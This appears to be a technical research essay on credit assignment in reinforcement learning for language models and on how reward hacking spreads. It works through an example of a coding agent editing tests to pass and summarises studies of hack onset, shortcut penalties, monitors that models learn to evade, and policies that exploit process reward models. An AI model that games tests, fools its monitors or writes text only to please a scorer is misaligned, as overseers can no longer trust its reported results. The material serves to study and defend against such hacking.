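Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and must first decide whether to repair the code or edit the tests. An honest repair passes 40% of the time, and editing the tests passes 95% of the time. The agent currently edits the tests in 10% of its attempts.

The value before the decision is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.455. Editing the tests therefore has an advantage of +0.495, and the honest repair has an advantage of −0.055. If editing the tests earned no reward, the value would be 0.36, and the advantages would be −0.36 for editing and +0.04 for repairing.

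Broadcast credit gives the same figures on average, so branching only makes the estimate of +0.495 more precise. The sign would change if the reward changed, or if the agent became skilled enough for honest repairs to pass more than 95% of the time.

The edit gets accurate credit without branching. It almost always passes, so its broadcast credit has a variance of only about 0.05, and it takes seven continuations on each side for branching to reduce it. For the honest repair, the variance is 0.24, and three continuations on each side are enough. Branching therefore removes more noise from the credit for honest work than from the credit for a reliable hack, but with this reward the more precise credit for honest work is still negative.

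The credits change as the hack spreads, because the value they are compared with rises.

| Share of attempts that edit the tests | Value | Credit for editing | Credit for repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.455 | +0.495 | −0.055 |
| 50% | 0.675 | +0.275 | −0.275 |
| 90% | 0.895 | +0.055 | −0.495 |
| 10%, if edits earn nothing | 0.36 | −0.36 | +0.04 |

Once the agent edits the tests in nine attempts out of ten, editing gets very little credit, so a small advantage doesn't show that a step is harmless. Comparing editing directly with repairing would give a difference of +0.55 at every stage.

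An imperfect check can also turn the credit for editing tests negative. If a monitor catches edits at random and gives them zero reward, honest repair becomes the better option once the monitor catches more than 58% of them. But real monitors tend to miss particular kinds of hack. Suppose the monitor catches every edit that deletes a test and misses every edit that loosens one, and 80% of edits are deletions. Editing then passes only 19% of the time on average, and its credit is −0.19. At the next decision, however, loosening a test gets +0.76 and deleting one gets −0.19, and branching measures this difference as accurately as any other. If loosening ever makes up more than 42% of edits, editing earns more reward on average than repairing.

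### Credit for the plan before a hack

Suppose that in 20% of rollouts the agent writes "Let me see what the tests check" before deciding what to do. It edits the tests 50% of the time after writing this sentence and 10% of the time otherwise. The value is 0.675 after the sentence and 0.455 without it, so the average before the agent writes it is 0.499, and the sentence has an advantage of 0.675 − 0.499 = +0.176.

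A method that scores every step, such as VinePPO, will therefore reinforce the sentence, and then give a further +0.275 to an edit that follows it. It reinforces the sentence even in attempts that end in an honest repair. Broadcast credit also gives the sentence +0.176 on average, but with more noise. The sentence averages about −0.10 in attempts that end in an honest repair and +0.45 in attempts where the agent edits the tests.

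Reading the tests is normal for a programmer, and the sentence earns credit only because of what this policy tends to do next. If the policy never edited tests, the sentence would earn no credit. If edits earned zero reward, the sentence's advantage would be 0.20 − 0.328 = −0.128, and training would discourage the agent from looking at the tests, even when it would have used them properly.

If the reset comes after the sentence, successful edits in the new endings reinforce editing but give the sentence no credit, because SRPO masks the shared prefix. The sentence still gains credit from SRPO's ordinary group, so masking only prevents the resets from adding more.

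If developers correct for a known hack by removing credit only from the edit itself, the sentence keeps its +0.176, because that value was computed from continuations in which edits succeed. To change it, they have to correct the rewards of the continuations before computing any credit. This is easy to overlook in VinePPO, which discards its continuations after scoring them. A monitor that checks only the rollouts used for training would miss the hacks in those continuations, even though they raise the value of the prefixes leading to them.

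### Branches in the wrong place

Once the agent has edited the tests, nearly every continuation passes. When four continuations are sampled from that point, all four pass in 81% of groups, so every credit in those groups is zero. If the agent has instead committed to an honest repair, all four results are the same in only 16% of groups.

In the few mixed groups after an edit, every ending starts from the hack, so comparing them can't teach the agent to avoid the edit. At most, it teaches the agent to complete the hack more reliably. Comparing editing with repairing requires branches that start before the edit.

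The software also has to restore the test files. If it restores only the conversation, a sibling that runs after the edit will inherit the altered tests and may pass with almost any code. Editing the tests would then seem to have no effect on reward, and bad repairs would get the same reward as good ones.

Resets are also risky on very hard tasks, where honest successes can be as rare as they were on InT's maths problems. If a coding task has an honest success rate of one in a thousand, and 2% of new endings edit the tests, about 95% of the successful endings will be hacks. A lone success in a group of four gets a scaled credit of +1.73, and each of the three failures gets −0.58, even if the attempt was sensible.

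Ordinary rollouts from the prompt would have the same problem if honest success were equally rare. But SRPO restarts only from failed attempts, where the agent may already have lost its best chance of an honest solution. InT's filter would also be vulnerable on such a task. It keeps a replacement step if at least one of 32 continuations succeeds, so with these numbers, hacks alone would make it keep a useless replacement 46% of the time.

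### How soon a hack takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems to study what makes hacks spread sooner. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters in two environments, each with a deliberate loophole. In one, the model could define its own test function, and passing it earned the same reward as passing the real tests. In the other, the prompt showed some example tests, and the model could hard-code their answers. They recorded the *onset* of hacking, the first training step where at least half of the rollouts hacked.

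A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per prompt (16 to 64), and it varied between runs with identical settings. More rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier, which Deng and colleagues explain by noting that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack for training to reinforce. If the model hacks 1% of the time, 16 rollouts have a 15% chance of including a hack, and 64 have a 47% chance.

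This explanation is incomplete because, although a larger group is more likely to contain the hack, each hack makes up a smaller share of the update. In plain policy gradient the two effects nearly cancel, so going from 16 rollouts to 64 raises the average push towards the hack by only 5%. Dividing by the standard deviation changes this because it gives a lone success much more credit in a large group. If the only source of reward is a hack that appears in 1% of rollouts, the average push is then about 1.8 times as strong with 64 rollouts as with 16. Each step with 64 rollouts also uses four times as much data, so hacking that starts after fewer steps may not start after less computation.

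These runs didn't use branching, but siblings at a fork also form a group, so larger forks could have a similar effect. The risk is greater for methods designed to sample unusual options. TreeAdv makes siblings start with different tokens. If that first token determined the choice between repairing and editing, two such siblings would always include an edit, whereas two ordinary draws would include one only 19% of the time. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates.

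Deng and colleagues used their runs to build a simulator that tracks the chances of honest success, hacking and other failure on each problem. It also estimates how much reinforcing a hack on one problem increases hacking on others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset of hacking for eight unseen training recipes on the larger model, with an average error of 11.3%. Estimating the onset from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%.

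Some hacks spread much further than their initial frequency suggested. In the environment with visible tests, many programs passed the examples just because they were incomplete. Obvious hard-coding was much rarer at first but came to dominate training. The simulator ranked hacks as most contagious on a problem that asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. The sample hack for that problem returns memorized answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

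The order of training problems had a large effect on when hacking began. Deng and colleagues designed four orderings with help from the simulator, and in real training hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four baseline orderings. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems are left until late in training, when there are few honest successes to compete with the hacks.

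In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested the role of honest competition more directly. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let the models rewrite the test function. At first the models wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. After about ten steps they mostly went back to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and hacking became dominant. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

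With easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of them, did return to hacking. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10 out of 256 rollouts. Hacking took over sooner in both models as the limit was lowered.

The experiment supports the concern about resets on very hard tasks, because it made honest successes rarer while leaving the loophole open. It also suggests that when honest continuations from a prefix almost never succeed, developers should check what the successful continuations did before training on them.

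### Reducing the credit for shortcuts

Wu and Tang also tried to stop the hacking by reducing the reward of suspicious rollouts. They wrote pairs of sentences, unrelated to programming, that differed in whether the speaker was taking an illegitimate shortcut. They took the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut direction". During training, they scored each rollout by how far its activations pointed in that direction compared with others in the group.

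Their best version changes the reward r of any rollout with an above-average score z to

r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z, and α sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO then computes credit from the altered rewards. According to the paper, z comes from the last token of the prompt, but every rollout in a group has the same prompt and would get the same z, so the experiments presumably used activations from the rollouts.

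The effect of α shows why the sign of the credit matters. A successful program or hack earns 3.5, and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. With α = 1, a hack that scores one standard deviation above the group average keeps a reward of 0.94, still more than an honest failure earns. With α = 2, the same hack gets −1.62. Raising α from 1 to 2 reduced Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, and raising it further made little difference.

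The table shows the share of test problems on which each trained model hacked when it had the opportunity. The additive version subtracts a fixed multiple of z instead of scaling the reward. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, penalized rollouts that seemed to exploit the tests.

| Model | No intervention | Judge penalty | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
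| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 47.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | not tested | 47.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | not tested | 44.0% | 16.0% |

The models also solved more problems without hacking the tests. When Phi-4-mini had no access to the tests, it solved 12.0% of the LeetCode test problems after training with the multiplicative penalty, compared with 1.2% after training without a penalty. Preventing it from rewriting the tests throughout training worked better still, with 15.2% solved.

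The penalty depends on a rollout's score relative to its group, so if every rollout in the group hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. The penalty also applies to the whole rollout, so legitimate steps before a hack lose credit too. Branching could in principle remove credit more accurately if the software applied the penalty to every continuation before comparing them, though Wu and Tang did not test this.

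*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports that when a monitor made systematic errors, neither removing flagged rollouts from the data nor penalizing them stopped models from learning to hack. Penalties led models to hack in ways the monitor missed. One would expect this from the example of deleted and loosened tests.

Cloud's alternative, GRAFT, keeps the flagged rollouts but lets them update only a separate set of added parameters, which the developers remove after training. In models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, this reduced or stopped the unwanted behaviour while keeping the improvement on the intended tasks. The monitor does not affect the reward, so training does not reward the model for evading it. GRAFT controls which parameters learn from the flagged rollouts, whereas branching controls which parts of the text get credit.

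### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Rewarding only honest answers can still reinforce reasoning that favors hacking. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems that each came with one incorrect test. They told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for incorrect ones, and it wrote such special cases 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them with the instruction removed. The model then hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

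The reasoning in the training data probably caused this. The model that wrote the data mentioned the test cases in half of the traces and stated an intention to pass them in about a third, although every answer was honest. Training on the same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o, which had not written it, but reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. The researchers did not train on the answers alone, which would have been a more direct test of the reasoning's effect.

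Hacking fell when the instruction stayed in place during training. This control matters for branching because the expected policy gradient is correct only if the trained text comes from the policy in the same context. Removing the instruction broke that condition, because the model learned to produce thoughts about passing tests that it would rarely have had without the instruction.

Ordinary branches therefore shouldn't cause this problem, since the software samples them from the current policy and trains on them with the same prefix. In the test-editing example, giving edits zero reward assigns negative credit to the planning sentence, even if that sentence sometimes leads to honest repairs. The experiment's warning applies more to methods that train a model to imitate text generated under a different prompt. InT, for instance, generates replacement steps using a human solution, then trains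 the model to produce those steps without seeing the solution. If the prompt used to generate the steps encouraged shortcuts, the model could learn some of that reasoning from them, even if the continuation ended honestly.

### Credit rules under a weak monitor

A direct test would train the same model on the same hackable task with branch credit and with broadcast credit, using equal computation. Neither SimHack nor Wu and Tang's experiments include that comparison. The closest evidence comes from Park's Stanford student project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, which divides credit among agents instead of among the steps of one agent.

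Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own trainable add-on weights, exchanged messages about coding problems in a chat and submitted a program. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, acted as a monitor and produced a score between 0 and 1 based on the chat and the program. This score was the reward. Park ran the unit tests separately, without giving the monitor access to them, and defined the *over-reward gap* as the monitor's score minus the true pass rate.

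The experiment compared three rules for assigning credit. Under joint credit, every agent got the team's score. Under direct grading, the monitor scored each agent separately. Under counterfactual credit, the software resampled one agent's contribution, kept the others' fixed, and credited that agent with the difference in the monitor's score. The table shows the results on 50 new problems after 240 training steps, with standard errors across five seeds.

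| Credit rule | True pass rate | Monitor's score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Direct grading | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Counterfactual | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The difference in the gap is too large to dismiss as noise between seeds. Park attributes it to rewarding each agent for its real effect, but that effect is on the monitor's score, not on whether the program works. An agent that makes bad code sound convincing raises that score, so an accurate counterfactual comparison should reward it.

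A weaker training signal could explain the result instead. The monitor's score averaged 0.6 to 0.75, and replacing one agent's messages probably changes it by much less than that. The counterfactual rule would then make smaller updates, and the agents would learn less about how to raise the score. Park also describes multiplying the agent's own reward by the team's GRPO advantage, which would sometimes reward an agent for lowering the score. For example, an agent that lowers the score by 0.2 in an attempt with an advantage of −1 would receive +0.2. A control that matched the size of the updates would show whether the rule itself matters.

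The gap also depends on how well the agents code. Across the held-out evaluations, the monitor gave failed programs an average score of 0.61 and working programs 0.73. With those averages, a team that passes 50% of problems would have a gap of about 0.17, and one that passes 60% would have a gap of about 0.08, even if they were equally persuasive. The difference in pass rates could therefore account for about 0.09 of the 0.22 difference between joint and counterfactual credit.

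Resampling an agent's messages while keeping later replies also differs from sampling continuations from a restored prefix, where the other agents would respond to the new message. Park's results make it worth testing branch credit against a weak monitor, but they give little reason to expect branching to prevent hacks.

### How habits spread

Training changes habits as well as individual actions, and a habit such as thinking about the grader can appear in many different tasks. For a habit that appears in a share p of rollouts, and that the policy controls with a single adjustable tendency, the average push towards it is

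p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the average reward when the policy adopts the habit and R₀ is the average when it doesn't. For the planning sentence, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.675 − 0.455), or about 0.035. Broadcast and branch credit both have this average. Branching gives a direct way to estimate the difference R₁ − R₀, by sampling continuations with and without the habit from the same prefix.

A habit can also spread without earning any reward. Suppose that after the planning sentence, the agent tends to leave confident comments in the code, which don't affect the tests. The comments get zero branch credit, but they become more common as the planning sentence becomes more common. Accurate credit for each step doesn't prevent this, because the planning sentence has a real effect on the reward. Connections inside the network may spread habits further, and plain branching doesn't change the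 average update there either.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to study when training favours *reward-seeking*, a habit of reasoning about how to get reward and acting on it. In the model, each rollout either uses this reasoning or relies on what the policy has learned about the particular task. Both approaches improve with practice, and improvement on one task can carry over to others. Training can favour reward-seeking because it starts out more effective or because it improves faster.

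More varied training tasks can favor reward-seeking, because reasoning about the grader applies in every environment, while a trick that works in one may be useless in the next. In simulations where reward-seeking was more effective on average than the local tricks and carried over between environments at least as well, adding environments made it more likely to dominate. More variety could also offset a lower starting rate of reward-seeking. The article describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeker at all.

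Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) formalises this kind of argument into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real training runs. It also predicts that, when total computation is fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Branching might therefore slightly disfavour such strategies if developers offset its extra computation by training on fewer tasks, but this is speculation.

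The evidence that ordinary training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader would reward one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

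## Step scores from a learned model

VinePPO and the tree methods sample new continuations throughout training. Another approach uses less compute by sampling them once, in advance, and training a process reward model on the results to predict how continuations from each step would turn out. The reward model can then score every step of a rollout in a single pass, without further sampling. However, errors in the training labels carry over into the credits, and the policy can learn to write steps that the reward model overrates.

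### Labels from continuations

Early process reward models learned from people who marked each step of a solution as right or wrong, as in PRM800K, a large set of human labels for maths solutions. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the people with sampling. A model called the completer continues several times from the end of each step, and software checks the final answers. If K of N continuations succeed, the step gets one of two labels:

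soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Training Mistral-7B with PPO on the resulting step scores raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

The table applies both rules to the rectangle solution from the VinePPO example, with the same invented success counts.

| Step | Successes after it | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
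| 1. Let the width be w, so the length is w + 3. | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2. Then w² + 3w − 40 = 0. | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3. This factors as (w − 5)(w + 8) = 0. | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 4. The width is 5 and the length is 8. | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 5. The perimeter is 5 + 8 = 13. | 0 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label estimates the value after a step, whereas VinePPO's credit is the change in value. The first four steps are all correct, but the later ones get higher soft labels because less of the problem remains. The hard label is the same for all four, but it depends heavily on N, the number of continuations. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the step gets a hard label of 1 in 57% of cases with 8 continuations and in 81% with 16.

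Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried stricter hard labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed. The scorers got worse as the threshold rose, so requiring only one success worked best.

### Why a label is not correctness

Scoring a step by its continuations can be wrong, because a strong completer can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a right step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 maths solutions in which people marked the first mistake. It ran eight continuations from every step with each of four completers, and took the first step with no successful continuations as the estimated mistake.

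Estimates that came too early were concentrated on questions the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen completer, estimates that came too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, because it could correct the mistake and still reach the right answer.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human labels on part of PRM800K. Across seven models, the two agreed 61.0 to 66.5% of the time. They then had a language model read the successful continuations and count a continuation as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step. This raised agreement to between 66.7 and 71.0%, so most of the disagreement remained.

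Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on three kinds of label. The F1 score in the table combines how often a scorer finds the first mistake in a flawed solution with how often it accepts one with no mistakes. The last column gives the accuracy from choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
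| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The labels rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Labels based on final answers are slightly better for picking correct answers but much worse for finding mistakes. None of the three scorers beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

Both groups cleaned the labels. Zhang and colleagues kept about 40% of the data, using only solutions where the continuations and a language model judge agreed on the first mistake. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on the filtered data reached an F1 of 73.5. Ding and colleagues selected questions that the completer usually solves. Near the estimated mistake, they divided each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question and capped the result at 1. In the rectangle example, that success rate is 5/9, so every correct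 step would get a label of 1. Their changes raised F1 from 19.9 to 59.1.

However, a label that differs from correctness isn't necessarily wrong for assigning credit, because a mistake that the policy always corrects doesn't reduce the reward. The more serious problem is that the labels describe the completer rather than the policy being trained. If a strong completer can recover from a mistake but the policy can't, the scorer will be too lenient.

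The scorer also becomes outdated as the policy changes. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that training moves the policy further from the text the scorer learned from, so the scorer has to extrapolate. Live branching avoids this by sampling from the current policy.

### Scores with a measure of uncertainty

Labels based on a few continuations are also noisy. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a scorer, BetaPRM, that predicts a range of plausible success rates as well as a single score. The range is a Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration κ, and its standard deviation is

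σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

A score of 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.22 if κ is 3 and 0.04 if κ is 99. During training, the scorer learns to give high probability to the observed number of successes, K out of N.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, training a scorer to fit the noisy ratio K/N gives the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as fitting K successes in N independent trials. Ordinary training therefore already allows for sampling noise in its average prediction, although Li and colleagues argue that it forces the scorer to fit K/N as if it were exact. BetaPRM's contribution is the estimate of reliability.

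That estimate helped choose among 16 answers to maths problems with images. Penalizing answers with many uncertain steps raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over an ordinary scorer, depending on the model. These tests didn't involve reinforcement learning, where the policy might learn to produce bad steps that get high scores with low uncertainty.

### Steps that only the scorer likes

A learned model scores each step from its text, so the policy can earn credit for steps that look promising but don't improve the final result. Live branching doesn't reward such steps, though it can still reward a step that exploits a flaw in the final check.

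In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. They ran the experiment with two process reward models.

The first, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success, and its score for the last step served as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average reward from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain.

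The second scorer, from Qwen, detects mistakes, and the lowest step score was the reward. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that detects only mistakes would not penalize it.

The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so it had few ways to raise its score without exploiting the scorer. The experiment shows how badly a scorer can fail when used alone, but not how often it would fail on problems the policy can solve.

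Other hacks exploit how the scorer reads an answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that appended a different problem to their answer. The scorer evaluated that problem instead of the assigned one and gave a perfect score.

### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame much of this hacking on the way training combines step scores. The standard rule credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Their method, PURE, instead gives the rollout's lowest score to every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one, and gives later steps zero.

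The table applies both rules to a failed attempt with invented scores, before subtracting a baseline.

| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Names a suitable method | +0.7 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Makes a calculation error | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| States the wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, restating the problem gets positive credit even though the attempt fails. Adding another safe sentence with a score of +0.9 would raise the opening's credit from +0.5 to +1.4. Stopping after the second step would instead raise it to +1.6, so the policy can learn to plan without solving the problem.

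When the step scores are combined by taking their minimum, safe sentences can't make up for the error. But stopping before the error still gives a higher score, because the lowest remaining step score is +0.7. The Qwen scorer had the same weakness.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove that adding steps to the end of an answer can raise its average step score but never its minimum. They also searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score from the same Qwen model. Padding the solution with confident-sounding checks produced 44 such edits when they averaged the step scores, but only one when they took the minimum. The largest gain under averaging was 0.294.

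The minimum makes more sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct, because the lowest score then identifies the step most likely to be wrong. When scores estimate future success, a low one may just mean that the problem is hard and most of the work remains. Zhang and colleagues found that for choosing among answers, the minimum worked well for scorers trained on human labels, while the last step's score worked better for those trained on labels from continuations. PURE's scorer was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, so PURE's results may not carry over to scorers trained on continuations.

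PURE's credit rule also doesn't exactly follow the gradient of the minimum. Suppose the first two steps score +0.5 and +0.3. If the third step scores +0.6, the minimum stays at +0.3 and the third step gets zero credit. If the third step scores +0.1 instead, it becomes the new minimum and gets +0.1, so the worse step gets more credit. Crediting each step with the change it makes to the lowest score so far would fix this, giving 0 to the better step and −0.2 to the worse one.

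### PURE's results and collapses

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared process scores alone, final-answer checks alone, and a mixture in which every problem had process scores and a tenth also had answer checks. The table shows the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Process scores | Answer checks | Mixture |
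|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with process scores alone, but the five benchmark scores it lists average 48.3%. For this model, the mixture's 5-point lead over process scores alone comes almost entirely from nine extra correct answers on a 40-problem benchmark. On the other four benchmarks, its lead averages 0.6 points.

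The gain in speed is clearer. Both methods that used process scores needed about 30% as many updates as training with answer checks alone to reach the same accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems.

The choice between the sum and the minimum had a much larger effect. With the sum, training collapsed at update 25, even when the reward included answer checks. By update 80, average accuracy was about 30%, below the model's starting point. With the minimum, training on process scores alone stayed stable for over 200 updates. At update 270, however, the process reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. This happened in every run that used process scores alone.

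The researchers identified three kinds of hack.

| What the policy wrote | Why it earned reward | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, but no solution | The sum rewarded high-scoring planning steps | Use the minimum |
| One extremely long step | The baseline penalized answers with more steps | Compute the baseline per token |
| "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing | The scorer reads from left to right and doesn't know that no solution will follow | Check some final answers |

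*ScalePRM* reports similar problems with the number of steps. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, policies split simple operations into many easy steps. When the reward for each correct step was divided by the total number of steps, policies put the whole solution into a single step.

Answer checks don't prevent every collapse. In another run with the mixture, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores. At update 361, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these answers zero reward didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

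### Rewarding progress under another policy

Step scores can also measure progress instead of correctness. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, train *process advantage verifiers* to predict how much a step changes the chance of success when a different policy, the *prover*, finishes the solution. The training credit for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

Here π is the policy being trained, μ is the prover, and α sets the weight of the progress bonus. If the prover were the policy itself, the bonus would only make the usual update larger, because both terms would push the policy in the same direction.

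A different prover can make small differences easier to detect. Suppose the policy succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 10% after another. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps a correct one would succeed 18.5% and 34.4% of the time, widening the gap from 5 points to about 16. But if the policy succeeds 50% and 70% of the time, the same prover reaches 94% and 99%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 5. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step, so its success rate can't be used to separate good steps from bad ones.

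In the paper's theory, a good prover's advantages differ clearly between the steps the policy might take, but don't conflict too strongly with the policy's own advantages. A prover weaker than the policy can therefore still be useful.

In reinforcement learning with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the bonus raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards alone. Models trained with the bonus also reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations, though this doesn't count the sampling needed to train the verifier. The best prover for both policies was the 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning, even though each policy soon surpassed it.

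When the bonus was the prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate, the policy exploited it by beginning every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and often failed to solve the problem. A prover that could already solve the problem can solve it just as well after that sentence, so the step earns a high bonus while barely changing the success rate.

The policy can still exploit progress scores if the verifier makes mistakes. Each step's bonus measures only that step's effect on the predicted success rate, so a step the verifier overrates keeps its bonus, and later steps are penalized when the prediction falls again. The bonus also changes what training optimizes, since it can reward a step that helps the prover but leaves the policy with a solution it can't finish.

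Later designs try to tie step scores more closely to the final result. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trains a scorer whose step rewards depend on the final outcome. With two earlier kinds of process scorer, the reward rose quickly while answers became repetitive and accuracy fell, but training with the new scorer stayed stable. *VeriGate* (2026) adds step scores to GRPO while aiming to keep the final-answer check reliable.

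## Testing a training run for hacks by branching

Sampling continuations can also show what a training run has been reinforcing. An investigator freezes a checkpoint, cuts off its attempts partway through, samples continuations from those points and measures the outcomes. Because the results don't feed into training, the investigator can draw many samples from a few suspicious attempts.

### Rewards that come too early

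Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, introduced TRACE, a test for shortcuts that a model's written reasoning doesn't mention. It relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that uses one could earn its reward long before it finishes reasoning. The test has five steps:

1. Cut the reasoning at several points, such as 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
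2. At each cut, close the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
3. Sample answers and average their proxy reward. The maths experiments used five answers per cut.
4. Plot the average against the share of the reasoning kept. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.
5. Flag the response if its score is higher than the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

The table shows two invented responses. With evenly spaced cuts, the area is roughly the average of the rewards.

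| Reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

Branch credit could miss the second response. If the policy copies the leaked answer in every attempt, ordinary continuations succeed from every prefix, so no step changes the value. TRACE can still flag the response because it measures how much reward the model can get without further reasoning.

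Wang and colleagues planted loopholes and trained models to exploit them. In one maths environment, each problem was numbered with its correct answer. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. A model trained with leaked answers scored 75.2% when the prompt contained the correct answer, 19.6% when it contained no answer and 1.3% when it contained a wrong answer. A model trained without the loophole scored about 27% in all three cases.

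The baseline was a text monitor, a 72-billion-parameter model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. Over eight maths comparisons, TRACE had an average F1 score of 0.91 and the monitor had 0.60. F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. In three coding comparisons, TRACE averaged 0.61 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor averaged 0.22.

The paper's headline gains are over 65% in maths and over 30% in coding. The maths figure must be a relative gain, since the largest gap was 48 points. But the eight comparisons average a relative gain of only 51%.

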